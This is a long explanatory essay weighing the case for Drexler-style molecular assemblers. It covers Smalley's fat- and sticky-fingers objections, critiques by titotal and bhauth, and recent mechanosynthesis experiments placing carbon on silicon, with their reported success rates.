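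He also told GiveWell that manufactured machines were unlikely to outperform organisms at organisms' own tasks. That may be true, but it matters mainly for machines that would compete with organisms. A factory that makes computer parts, for example, would not need to grow faster than algae. A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion of Jones's views, points out that *Nanosystems* is mostly about tasks that organisms don't perform.

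### Why nature might lack diamond machines

No known organism builds itself diamond parts. This might be because such parts are impossible, or useless, or because evolution had no way to reach them. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the last explanation. Each mutation has to survive natural selection on its own before others can build on it, whereas a designer can make ten changes at once even if the first nine are useless alone.

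Even a beneficial mutation spreads slowly. According to the If Anyone Builds It supplement, a mutation that gives a 3% reproductive advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6% chance of spreading at all. An improvement that needs several gene variants at once is much harder to spread. If it needs five, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five by chance, and that individual's offspring will usually not inherit all five.

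The supplement counts only three freely rotating wheels that have evolved: ATP synthase, the bacterial flagellum (a spinning tail that drives the cell along) and a similar tail in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. All three are very useful, but wheels are hard to evolve because a wheel and its bearing are useless without each other. Diamond would probably be harder still. An organism would need to make a reactive carbon fragment, shield it from water and put it in the right place before it got any benefit from the diamond.

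Jones answers part of this well in *If biology is so smart*, on Soft Machines. He agrees that it would be absurd to think biology has solved every problem optimally, but argues that its solutions get better the closer they are to the nanoscale. Molecular machines evolved first, so evolution has had the most time to improve them and began with the fewest constraints from earlier designs. Eyes and other large structures came later and had to reuse existing parts. This is a good reason to expect ATP synthase to be hard to beat as a protein machine working in water. It is a weaker reason to think that no non-protein machine could do better, because an early start doesn't help evolution reach a design that has no useful intermediate stages.

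How strongly the absence of diamond parts in living cells counts against diamond machinery depends on how likely evolution was to produce it. Suppose someone initially gives useful diamond machinery a 50% chance of being possible. If evolution had a 50% chance of producing it where possible, its absence should lower that estimate to 33%. If evolution had only a 5% chance, the estimate should fall to 49%. The reply that evolution would probably have missed diamond machinery anyway therefore removes most of this evidence against it, but adds none in its favour.

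### The quarrel over covalent bonds

The supplement also suggests that cells use such weak attractions because they help proteins evolve. Because weak forces fold proteins, a small mutation often gives a slightly different protein that still works, and natural selection can then favour it. In a structure full of strong bonds, useful small changes would be rarer.

Yudkowsky had made a cruder version of this point for years, saying that van der Waals forces rather than covalent bonds held proteins together. He compared these forces to static cling, and by 2023 he was describing his imagined killer machines as "covalently bonded" equivalents to biology. That year titotal objected that biology is already covalently bonded. A protein's backbone is one long covalent chain. In a typical folded sheet of protein, titotal counted about 90% covalent bonds and 10% hydrogen bonds, which are weaker. In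 some proteins, covalent links between sulphur atoms also pin the folds together.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the weakest links, because a structure fails at those first. Steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He is right about the folded shape of most proteins. Unfolding a typical protein takes roughly 20 to 60 kilojoules per mole, less than a fifth of the energy needed to break one carbon–carbon bond. But he conceded that the explanation does not work well for bone, whose individual bonds are about as strong as those in diamond. He attributed bone's weakness mainly to irregularities and fault lines.

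An organic chemist who commented on titotal's essay explained that counting bonds is a poor way to settle the matter. Many weak bonds that share a load can outlast a strong one. About 35 hydrogen bonds, at roughly 10 kilojoules per mole each, have the same total energy as one carbon–carbon bond. A long enough strand in a collagen fibre snaps when pulled before it slides out. Strength also differs from toughness, which is resistance to cracking. Ordinary diamond is very strong but brittle, and readers pointed out that bone is tougher.

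In the notes to their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares now say that proteins have covalent backbones and that diamond is more fragile than iron. titotal described the biology more accurately than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky's underlying point still holds, since a solid with a dense network of covalent bonds can be much stiffer and harder than a folded protein. But the doubtful part of the case for assemblers is whether a machine could build with diamond atom by atom, and diamond's strength is no evidence that it could.

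titotal also argued that weak bonds are useful, because an enzyme that grips a molecule loosely can let it go again. That is true of enzymes, but the chemist noted that some small catalysts have entirely covalent structures and do the same sort of job, though they are generally less active. A machine that handles molecules does not have to be as floppy as a protein.

### Four supposed advantages over cells

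Also in 2023, the pseudonymous blogger bhauth went through the supposed advantages of nanobots over cells one at a time and rejected them all. Bhauth defined nanobots as self-copying microscopic machines that work differently from all known life and are superior to it. A machine that used too much energy to compete with living things, for example, would fail this standard but could still be possible. Thomas Kwa, in one of the more detailed replies, thought all of bhauth's objections were consistent with humans building a self-copying diamond machine in under 500 years, given good research practices, software and perhaps some narrow AI tools. Several of the objections, such as the difficulty of melting material at a tiny scale, concern methods that Drexler did not propose. Four of the others are worth testing.

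A machine that builds by adding atoms to a surface exposes every atom before covering it, so bhauth argues that building aluminium this way in air or water would produce aluminium oxide or hydroxide throughout. Finished aluminium parts would also oxidise in air, forming a layer about 3 nanometres thick. That layer takes up less than 2% of a cube one micrometre across but about 94% of a cube 10 nanometres across.

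One reader suggested building the metal parts without oxygen present and then coating them. bhauth replied that carrying metal atoms to the site would be hard without water and proteins, and that the coating would have to cover every exposed surface. The reader accepted that exposed metal parts would have a minimum size. For bare aluminium in air, this minimum is close to a physical limit. But gold does not rust, and Drexler's main designs use diamond-like solids, so the limit rules out some materials but not assemblers in general.

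Small parts attract each other strongly, and bhauth says they would clump together and jam without water between them. bhauth considers a vacuum even worse, because gas would leak in whenever the machine took in material, and pumping it out would take too much energy. Kwa answers that parts cannot clump if covalent bonds hold them in place, and that pumping takes little energy. Emptying a cubic micrometre against atmospheric pressure takes at least 10⁻¹³ joules. A cell of that volume would need about 40,000 times as much energy to copy itself, assuming a kilocalorie per gram, the order of magnitude Kwa gives.

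This disposes of the energy objection for a single emptying, but not for a machine that leaks constantly. The cost then depends on how well its seals and selective pumps work. Nor does fixing the parts in place fully answer the clumping objection, since a machine needs some parts that move, and a moving arm can stick to a wall. bhauth has shown that a dry machine needs careful design, but not that every design fails. This is an open design question. (Smalley's claim that enzyme-like control of reactions needs water is a separate argument.)

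Heat helps molecules get over energy barriers, so a machine that ran hot might carry out reactions that cells cannot. bhauth replies that an enzyme must change shape to work, so it needs some weak attractions that can break and re-form. These attractions fail when it gets too hot. Some organisms grow at 100 °C, but bhauth says none could live at 200 °C.

This argument is convincing for proteins. But the average thermal energy at 200 °C is only about 60% higher than at room temperature, so attractions about 60% stronger should hold roughly as well. Kwa suggests using materials in which they are twice as strong. A molecule can also change shape without breaking any bonds, because its parts can rotate around a single covalent bond. In a simple hydrocarbon, this rotation takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed to break the bond. It is an open question whether anyone can design a good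 catalyst that works at high temperatures this way. Assemblers may not need one, because mechanosynthesis is supposed to use mechanical force where ordinary chemistry uses heat.

Building diamond at ordinary temperatures requires very reactive carbon fragments. bhauth argues that these would destroy any enzyme, that no enzyme-like system could plausibly make them, and that they would need a high vacuum. bhauth also asks how a machine with a diamond shell could open it to reproduce, since there is no way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature.

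Kwa proposes a shell of panels with airtight joints. The parent would build its offspring inside, together with a second folded shell, then join the two shells and unfold them before the machines separated. bhauth objects that this would not be airtight. Neither produced a detailed design, so the question remains open. The claim that nobody can remove the atoms looks weaker than it did in 2023, because the CBN Nano Technologies team has since used positional control to remove silicon atoms from a silicon surface. However, the team worked in a laboratory vacuum, and carbon in diamond is harder to remove. The need for reactive fragments follows from the chemistry of diamond. Any designer working at low temperature would face it, and would also need to keep water and oxygen away from the fragments.

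The objections about metals, dry machinery and diamond all depend largely on whether a machine this small can keep its interior sealed, so a design that achieved this would weaken all three. If no design can, a free-living diamond replicator is impossible, but a nanofactory might still work, since its builders could put it inside an ordinary vacuum chamber.

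## Smalley's argument that reactions cannot be controlled by positioning atoms

An assembler sealed against air and water would still have to make the right bonds form inside it. Richard Smalley argued that no machine could do this by moving atoms into place. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology, but in his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never".

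### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley had tried out the argument four years earlier in a newspaper interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He said that 10 or 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, so a machine would have up to 60 separate motions to control. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, copied out long extracts from the 2001 version, and Freitas and Merkle quote its estimate of the number of atoms. It has five premises and a conclusion:

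1. When a machine adds an atom to a structure, the bonds that form depend on the position and identity of all the atoms nearby. In an ordinary reaction, five to 15 atoms matter, in a space about a nanometre across.
2. To control the reaction, the machine must control every one of those atoms.
3. To control an atom, it must hold that atom with a separate manipulator.
4. Manipulators consist of atoms too, so there is no room for enough of them in such a small space. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem.
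5. A manipulator sticks to the atom it holds, so it will often be unable to release the atom in the right spot. This is the "sticky fingers" problem.
6. Therefore self-copying mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world".

Premise 1 is ordinary chemistry. Premise 4 is also right if the machine needs a dozen fingers, because even a finger that tapers to a single atom gets wider further back. If each finger were a cone whose sides sloped 30 degrees from its axis, at most seven could meet at a point on a flat surface.

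Premises 2 and 3 make the argument apply to every design, because any machine consists of atoms. If control required gripping each atom separately, no designer could get around the lack of room, and Smalley would have found a physical limit. Premise 5 is too weak to establish such a limit. Smalley called both problems "fundamental", but he claimed only that release is "often" impossible, so a designer could look for the cases where it works.

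### Why no machine has to hold every atom

In an open letter to Smalley in April 2003, Drexler replied that assemblers "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". He proposed to position reactive molecules, not individual atoms. A tool would hold a molecule by a bond and bring it to the right place. The molecule's other atoms would need no fingers because their bonds already keep them next to their neighbours. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), published that December in Chemical & Engineering News, includes this letter and three more.

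Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. Drexler was right about the technical proposal, but his popular writing had encouraged Smalley's mistake. He had promised machines that would bond atoms in virtually any stable pattern, and he admitted in 1990 that he had sometimes used language suggesting "literal atom-by-atom construction".

Jones, though no supporter of assemblers, rejected this part of Smalley's case. In Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, he pointed out that the same reasoning would make ordinary chemistry impossible. Chemists picture the energy of a group of atoms as a landscape, with one dimension for each way an atom can move. The starting molecules sit at the bottom of one valley and the products at the bottom of another. The easiest route between them crosses a pass, whose height is the energy barrier. Nothing holds the atoms in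 position in a flask, but they still follow this route because any other would take them over much higher ground. A few side valleys lead to unwanted products.

A rigid tool controls six motions, three of position and three of orientation. In a reaction with 60 motions, Smalley's figure, the energy landscape determines the other 54, whereas in a flask it determines all 60. Jones concluded that fixing one reactant to a surface and steering the other should make the reaction easier to control.

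Experimenters had already controlled reactions without a finger for each atom. *CU physicists probe secrets of chemical bonding, a molecule at a time* describes how Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee of Cornell University used a single microscope tip to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom. Jones cites a second experiment, in which a tip joined two molecules of iodobenzene into biphenyl. He adds that the experimenters worked at 20 kelvins to keep the molecules still and had to inject electrons from the tip to make them react. The reaction was therefore not purely mechanical, but Scheffel, Wong and colleagues (2026) have since used mechanosynthesis to build short carbon chains on silicon.

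In his first reply, Smalley welcomed Drexler's agreement that atom-gripping fingers could not work. He then argued that positioning whole molecules would be even harder, because each molecule brings more atoms to control. This argument merely repeats premise 2 on a larger scale. He made a better argument in his last letter, where he accepted that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want".

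In terms of Jones's landscape, Smalley was now claiming that the side valleys are usually easier to reach than the intended one. Drexler had already answered that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer must change the conditions or the target. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. By this point they were arguing about how many reactions position can control, rather than whether it can control any.

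Drexler claimed that "for suitably chosen reactants" a tool could complete a million steps a second with the reliability of a computer switch. A rough calculation shows how low the reaction's energy barrier must be. Atoms held against each other vibrate about 10¹³ times a second, and the chance that any one vibration takes them over a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT), where kT is the thermal energy, 0.026 eV at room temperature. If the tool holds the reactants together for a microsecond, the reaction would fail about one time in eight with a barrier of 0.4 eV, and almost never with a barrier of 0.3 eV. Radicals often react over barriers lower than this, so the requirement is reasonable, but the same radicals also react easily with things the designer doesn't want them to react with.

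### Enzymes, water and dry chemistry

Smalley's second argument began with a concession. He agreed that if an assembler used something like an enzyme or a ribosome, it could do precise chemistry. He then argued as follows:

1. To control a reaction precisely, a tool must surround the reactants with a large, carefully arranged group of atoms that activates them and guides them together, as an enzyme does.
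2. A tool of this kind works only in a liquid, which for known enzymes is water.
3. Chemistry in water cannot make crystals of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium.
4. So an assembler could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology".

Smalley had held part of this view for years. He told Pescovitz in 1997 that a robot's finger could not build with atoms by itself, but said of a finger with a catalyst or enzyme at its tip, "then I think you can do it". Preuss, in *Nanosecrets of Everyday Things*, quotes his remark that molecular assemblers have long existed: "We call them catalysts." Smalley therefore accepted that molecules could control reactions precisely, but doubted that a mechanical arm could do so without an enzyme's help. He thought that relying on enzymes would limit the machine to biology's materials. He argued that a machine that worked without water would need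 "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

Premise 2 is false. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a partisan reply from the organisation Drexler chaired, cites Zaks and Klibanov's 1984 finding that many enzymes that normally work in water also work in organic solvents with little or no water. Some, including lipase and alcohol dehydrogenase, can act on molecules in a vapour. Enzymes used this way often keep some tightly bound water and tend to work more slowly, and none builds metals or diamond. The experiments therefore removed Smalley's reason for confining enzyme-like tools to water, but did not supply the tools Drexler needed.

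Drexler's main answer was what he called "machine-phase" chemistry, which does not depend on enzymes. In it, conveyors and moving arms bring the reactants together, replacing the solvent and random motion of a flask. He proposed attaching chemical groups beside the reactive part of a tool to reproduce the effects of a solvent or catalyst. He also pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by chemical vapour deposition, in which a gas reacts to leave a solid coating on a surface.

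To grow diamond in this way, chemists use a hot gas containing hydrogen atoms and carbon fragments. The hydrogen atoms strip hydrogen from the growing surface, and the fragments bond to the exposed sites. This is a good counterexample to the claim that selective chemistry needs a liquid or anything like an enzyme, but it is less helpful as a model for an assembler. The fragments land at random, and the conditions determine which crystal forms. The surface usually has to be at several hundred degrees, and hydrogen atoms continually etch away wrongly bonded carbon. An assembler building a chosen pattern would have to avoid mistakes or correct them in some other way.

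Smalley also asked practical questions in his letters, including how a nanobot would detect a damaged tool and how it would find and correct errors. Drexler answered only in outline, saying that factory engineers solve such problems with computers, noise margins and spare parts, and referred him to *Nanosystems*. The magazine printed a drawing of one proposed chemical reaction, but Drexler did not list a set of reactions that would be enough to build a machine.

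Smalley left at least as much unanswered. He never explained how reactions in a flask occur without fingers to control the atoms, and he offered no evidence that only a few reactions would work. He wrote that by failing to provide a working strategy, Drexler had "implicitly" agreed that the idea could not work, which does not follow. Smalley closed by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children."

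### The chemists' critique of 1990

Chemists had raised several of these points long before Smalley did. Garfinkel (1990), a science journalist with a degree in chemistry, put the doubts of MIT chemists to Drexler in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, published in *Whole Earth Review*. One of the chemists, Robert Silby, objected that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts when they vibrate and bend. Drexler replied that everything vibrates and bends, including working machines, and that the amount is what matters.

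Another chemist, Rick Danheiser, said that some structures in Drexler's mechanical computer "can't possibly exist". One contained a ring resembling cyclobutadiene, a square of four carbon atoms that reacts with other cyclobutadiene molecules even at 25 kelvins. Drexler answered that this reaction requires two rings to meet, which the machine would prevent. Chemists had already made versions that survive at room temperature because bulky side groups keep the rings apart. Drexler reported that Danheiser agreed when they discussed it. If Drexler is right, holding molecules in position can sometimes make more structures usable, because a designer can include molecules that would react with one another in a flask.

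Garfinkel raised a version of the sticky fingers problem before Smalley did. He wrote that a robot arm could easily pick up a lone atom but might need more energy than the machine had to release it. Molecular fragments would be easier to release, but the proteins that carry them usually fit only one or two kinds, and they either fail to pick up other fragments or "can't let go" of them. Drexler replied that an arm would switch between specialised tools with a standard handle, and that a few tools could make complex products through long series of simple steps. Garfinkel thought this only restated the problem, since Drexler had not said how so few tools could build so many things.

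The difficulty is making the right bond break, not supplying the energy to break it. Breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes less energy than two photons of green light carry, and forming the new bond to the workpiece can supply most or all of that energy.

### Which bond breaks first

When a tool withdraws after placing a fragment on the workpiece, it stretches both its own bond to the fragment and the fragment's bond to the workpiece. Both bonds carry the same force, so the weaker one tends to break. For the fragment to stay in place, that must be the bond to the tool, as in titotal's comparison with bricklaying.

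The strong bonding that would interfere with a tool placing an atom is useful when the tool is meant to remove one. For example, a carbon radical can pull a hydrogen atom from a silicon surface because hydrogen's bond to carbon is about 2 eV stronger than its bond to silicon.

Thermal motion occasionally breaks the stronger bond first. Let Δ be the difference between the energy barriers to breaking the two bonds while the tool is pulling. If the bonds are otherwise similar, the stronger one breaks first in roughly a fraction e^(−Δ/kT) of attempts. At room temperature, a gap of 0.1 eV gives about one failure in 50. For failures as rare as one in 10¹⁵, the rate Drexler calculated for placing a fragment at the wrong site, the gap must be about 0.9 eV, a quarter of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond. Pulling lowers both barriers and narrows the gap between them, so the bonds must differ in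 strength by more than 0.9 eV.

Bonds other than these two are also under tension, so the tip could snap further up, or the fragment could come away with a piece of the workpiece attached. The designer has to make the bond between tool and fragment the weakest of them all, but still strong enough to hold the fragment on its way to the workpiece.

A tool can satisfy both requirements if it holds the atom less strongly after delivering it. In the reaction drawn in Chemical & Engineering News, the tool carries a carbon atom on a double bond, which has two parts, called sigma and pi. According to the Foresight Institute, Merkle and a colleague calculated that the atom could insert itself into a pair of bonded carbon atoms on a diamond surface without crossing any barrier. The tool then turns 90 degrees, which breaks the pi part and leaves the atom with two bonds to the surface and one to the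 tool. Finally, the tool pulls away, which breaks the sigma part.

This was a calculation, and a real tip might behave differently. But it shows that designers can work on the sticky fingers problem. Besides turning the tool, they can change the atom that grips the fragment, or have the fragment form several bonds to the workpiece so that the bonds share the load.

A tool that simply pulls away can leave its fragment only where the workpiece holds it more tightly than the tool does. A tool that binds its fragment at 3 eV, for example, might deliver it to a site that binds it at 3.6 eV but not to one that binds it at 2.5 eV. The tool must also collect its next fragment from something that holds it more loosely than the tool does. Each fragment therefore moves from weaker bonds to stronger ones, and the machine or its suppliers must provide the energy to make the loosely bound starting material.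 Tools that twist can relax this rule, but no single tool will suit every fragment and every site.

### How many reactions would be enough

Smalley is right that atoms take up room, reactive tools stick to what they touch, and a reaction may have easier routes than the intended one. His arguments don't show that every assembler is impossible, but these constraints may limit which products a machine could make. How tight that limit is remains an open design question.

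Moriarty, whose own objections to assemblers are more detailed than Smalley's, also said that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis", although he thought Smalley's other criticisms important (IEEE Spectrum, *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*). In *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?*, Moriarty (2005) calls the concept of computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules "demonstrably valid". But he says *Nanosystems* lacks the detailed chemistry of each step for each material, which he likens to a computer's low-level machine language. He also considers the claim that assemblers could make virtually anything "fundamentally flawed".

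A short list of reactions would not necessarily mean a short list of products, as the ribosome shows. A machine that could only add carbon and hydrogen to diamond might make rods, gears and housings in many shapes, though it could not make copper wire. However, each reaction would have to work wherever the design required it, and a carbon atom at an edge or corner has different neighbours from one in the middle of a flat face. A tool that works on the face may fail at the edge, so even a few reactions could pose many separate problems.

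A machine that copies itself must also make its own tools. If a tool for placing carbon contains germanium, the machine needs a reaction that places germanium, and perhaps another tool to carry it out. A nanofactory could avoid this requirement if chemists made its tool tips in a flask and supplied them from outside. A replicator operating in the open, without that outside supply, would need reactions for making all of its own parts.

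## What experiments in placing single atoms have shown

Experimenters had been moving single atoms for more than a decade before Drexler and Smalley argued about whether position could control a reaction. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM dragged xenon atoms across a nickel surface with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which measures the current of electrons crossing the gap between its tip and a surface. The xenon atoms only rested on the metal, so no covalent bond formed or broke. A few years later, other experimenters used electrons from such a tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon. The electrons broke the covalent bonds between the hydrogen and the silicon, and the tip's position only aimed the electrons.

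In 2003, the year of the Drexler–Smalley letters, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan moved single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. They gently pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses forces instead of current, against a silicon surface to lift out a chosen atom and put one back into the hole.

*From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), a review by Moriarty's group at Nottingham, describes some of the experiments that followed. In 2008 experimenters repeatedly swapped atoms between a silicon-bearing tip and a surface containing tin, and wrote small patterns this way. The method depended on a lucky match between silicon and tin and doesn't transfer easily to other elements. In 2017 two teams used a tip to put single hydrogen atoms back on silicon, something the Nottingham group had tried and failed to do.

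The main difficulty throughout was the tip. Microscopists often repair a bad tip by pushing it into the surface, which rearranges the atoms at its end in ways they cannot see. This may not matter for imaging. One tip in the review looks mangled under an electron microscope but gave sharp pictures, because a single atom sticking out slightly further than the rest carries most of the current. The arrangement of these atoms matters a great deal for chemistry, since the reaction depends on which atom is at the end and what holds it there.

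### Calculations for a carbon-placing tool

Meanwhile, Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues were calculating how a tool might place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. They used density functional theory, the standard approximate method for calculating the energies of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics. Their tool was a cluster of adamantane cages that held the pair between two germanium atoms. According to titotal, the energy falls by about 3 eV when the tool lowers the pair onto the diamond, so the pair bonds readily. Leaving the pair there is harder, because withdrawing the tool empty takes about 5 eV, whereas withdrawing it with the pair still attached takes only about 3 eV.

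A microscope can easily supply 5 eV, which over 0.2 nm means a pull of about four billionths of a newton. But the same pull strains the bonds on both sides of the pair, which would explain why the germanium tool usually failed to deposit its load in the early simulations. titotal doubts the later, more elaborate simulation in which the tool always succeeded, because the system would always have to end in its higher-energy state. That doubt is reasonable but not conclusive, because the pull supplies the extra energy and the outcome depends on which bonds break first.

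The calculations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if they met end to end, and that a loaded tool would pull hydrogen off the side of another, so a factory would have to keep the tools apart.

Nobody could test the tool on diamond because Moriarty's experiments there produced only a few blurred images. Publications then dwindled, and in 2023 titotal judged the field "fairly dead". But Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by Damian Allis of CBN Nano Technologies, explains that some of the work had moved from journal articles to patent applications. The company published its first paper on its molecular tools in August 2025, and Freitas and Merkle co-wrote papers that followed.

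### A microscope turned upside down

CBN dealt with the tip's unknown structure by reversing the roles of tip and surface. Its tools are molecules, which chemists can make identical and whose structure they can check before using them. Each molecule stands on three legs on a silicon surface. Its body is an adamantane cage with a germanium atom in place of the top carbon. A pair of carbon atoms rises from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps the pair to keep it from reacting too early.

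The moving part of the microscope is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating it at 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts its point to a radius of about a micrometre and leaves a clean, flat terrace of orderly atoms, tens of nanometres across, at the top. This terrace is the building site, and each molecule below produces a separate image of it. To change tools, the experimenters move the pyramid sideways until the same site is above a fresh molecule.

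*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, published in December 2025, describes using this arrangement to remove hydrogen. The researchers first covered the terrace with hydrogen, one atom for each silicon atom at the surface. Raising the voltage to about 4 volts broke the iodine off a tool molecule and exposed a carbon radical. They lined up the radical with a chosen hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero, so that no current could drive the reaction. Then they pushed the two together by 0.2 nm, drew back and took another image. If nothing had changed, they pushed 0.05 nm deeper. In the example the paper illustrates, the hydrogen came away at 0.35 nm.

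Calculations show why the distance matters. Hydrogen bonds more strongly to carbon than to silicon, but when the two sides are 0.1 nm too far apart, the atom has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV. At 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, heat will never carry it over. Moving the two sides closer together lowers the barrier until it disappears.

This worked in 27 of 28 trials, but only 20 of those removed the intended atom. In the other seven, the tool took a single hydrogen atom from the wrong place. When the experimenters went on to remove a second atom near the first, all 24 trials removed an atom, and 21 removed the intended one. In the one outright failure, a tool broke between pushes, and the next push went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large part of the terrace, which the experimenters then had to cover again.

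### Adding carbon to silicon

Removing a hydrogen atom leaves a dangling bond, a silicon atom with an unpaired electron that will readily bond to something else. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* describes how, in May 2026, the team used pairs of dangling bonds as landing sites for carbon. Silicon atoms on this surface pair up into "dimers", which form long rows with troughs between them. The team used short voltage pulses to make two dangling bonds facing each other across a trough. They uncovered a tool some distance away so that its iodine would not contaminate the site, then brought its carbon pair up to the middle of the trough and pushed at zero voltage, as before.

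The carbon pair lay across the trough, bonded to silicon at both ends, in 184 of 197 trials. The team then put a second pair beside the first in 71 of 73 trials. Adding more carbon to one of the two pairs turned it into a four-carbon chain in 45 of 49 trials, and adding it to the other did so in 27 of 32. No one had previously reported such a chain on silicon. The longest chain has four carbon atoms, and the largest pattern is an X of nine separate pairs. At 4 K the structures stayed unchanged for as long as the team watched them, up to weeks for the pairs.

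Of the 351 trials, 24 failed. In nine, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead of delivering its carbon. Eleven left one-off features that the team could not explain. One wrong product appeared more than once, always during attempts to make the second four-carbon chain, probably because the incoming carbon or the lengthening chain had bonded to the neighboring chain. Such crowding could explain why the last step had the lowest success rate, 84%, but 32 trials are too few to be sure the drop is real.

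The same tool did much worse on bare silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, from June 2026, reports that the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 trials, or 54%. It often pulled out a silicon atom instead, and the carbon pairs it did deliver settled in three different positions. Hydrogen had evidently helped in the May experiments by blocking every site except the intended one. Smalley had warned that a robot arm pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. That was nearly true on bare silicon, but preparing the surface made the right reaction happen more than nine times out of ten.

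The original tool sometimes removed silicon, so the team designed another solely for that purpose. They replaced the germanium atom at the top of the cage with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can maintain. The team attributes the improvement to replacing a single atom. That is probably the main reason, but the legs changed too, and the trials don't separate the two effects.

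For these few reactions, the "sticky fingers" problem was an open design question, and the team found designs that resolved it.

Calculated bond strengths alone do not explain why the tool delivers its carbon. In the model used for the May paper, the carbon pair's bond to the tool's germanium has a strength of 5.200 eV and its bond to silicon 5.139 eV. The weaker silicon bond should break first, so the tool should take its carbon back. The difference of 0.06 eV is small, but it is about 180 times the thermal energy at 4 K, so if bond strength alone determined the result, the tool would almost never deliver anything. Either the calculation is off by a few hundredths of an electronvolt, which is normal for this method, or the geometry of the pull and the second dangling bond affect the result.

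The 93% yield is the share of trials that ended in the right change, and some of those trials may have included failed pushes. If a carbon pair bonded to the silicon and then came away with the tool, the tool and the silicon would look the same as before, and the experimenters would push again, deeper. Such failures only waste time, but nobody knows how common they are.

### How the experimenters identified their products

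Microscope images do not label atoms as carbon, so the team had to infer what it had made. A tool that has lost its iodine, delivered its carbon or picked up a hydrogen atom produces a recognisably different image of the terrace, and the apparent height also changes. The team then inspected the site with a fresh tool and compared the image with simulated images of possible products. Ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon–iodine bonds, produced the same change in the molecules, providing an independent check that the iodine had been lost.

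Images of this kind have misled experts before. Alonso Perez and colleagues recount how researchers announced in 2013 that they had used an atomic force microscope to see hydrogen bonds between molecules. The Nottingham group had seen similar lines between its molecules, exactly where it expected hydrogen bonds. It then turned out that a flexible molecule on the end of a tip bends as it passes between two others, which produces a sharp line in the image whether or not a bond is there. Another group confirmed this by imaging molecules whose nitrogen atoms sat close together without bonding, and the lines still appeared. Alonso Perez and colleagues warn that the most misleading images are often those that confirm what the experimenter expected.

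The evidence for the carbon pairs goes beyond similar images. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, a CBN paper from July, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) made what appear to be the same structures in another way. They let acetylene, which has two carbon atoms and two hydrogens, stick to bare silicon, then fired electrons at single molecules until the hydrogen came off. They saw three new features, matching the three positions in which the tool had left its carbon. Further pulses turned one feature into another, which suggests that all three contain the same atoms, and none turned back into acetylene. Ethylene, which has two carbons and four hydrogens, gave the same three features.

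This is good evidence that the features are bare carbon pairs. The evidence for their exact geometry depends more on simulation. MacLean and colleagues averaged simulated images of two tilted versions of the surface, shifted the energies to suit the experiment, and picked the version of density functional theory that put the electrons closest to the right voltage. For two of the carbon products, they used an electronic state that matched the experimental images better, although another state had a slightly lower calculated energy. These choices are defensible, but they make a good match between simulation and experiment weaker evidence than it looks.

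The four-carbon chains have less support, since no second method has produced them. The evidence for them is the change in the tool, calculations that put this arrangement more than 2 eV below the alternatives, and a simulated image with one feature that the real image lacks. The team attributes the difference to limited resolution. The intermediate steps are known only from simulation, because the microscope shows only the situation before and after them. In the proposed sequence, the carbon pair bonds to one silicon atom, stands upright for a moment after the tool releases it, and then topples across the trough to the second dangling bond.

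Outsiders can't easily check the images, because the company treats the data behind the June paper as intellectual property and considers requests for it case by case. It also holds patents on the method. The most useful check would be for another laboratory to repeat the work.

### From one step to a machine

The success rates so far are these:

| Reaction | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the intended hydrogen atom | 20 of 28 | 71% |
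| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

Multiplying the four success rates for carbon on prepared silicon gives about a 70% chance of building two finished chains from two prepared sites without a mistake. That doesn't include making the four dangling bonds. If the team had made those by pulling off hydrogen, at the rates it reported in December for hitting the right atom, the chance of completing all the steps without a mistake would have been about 28%.

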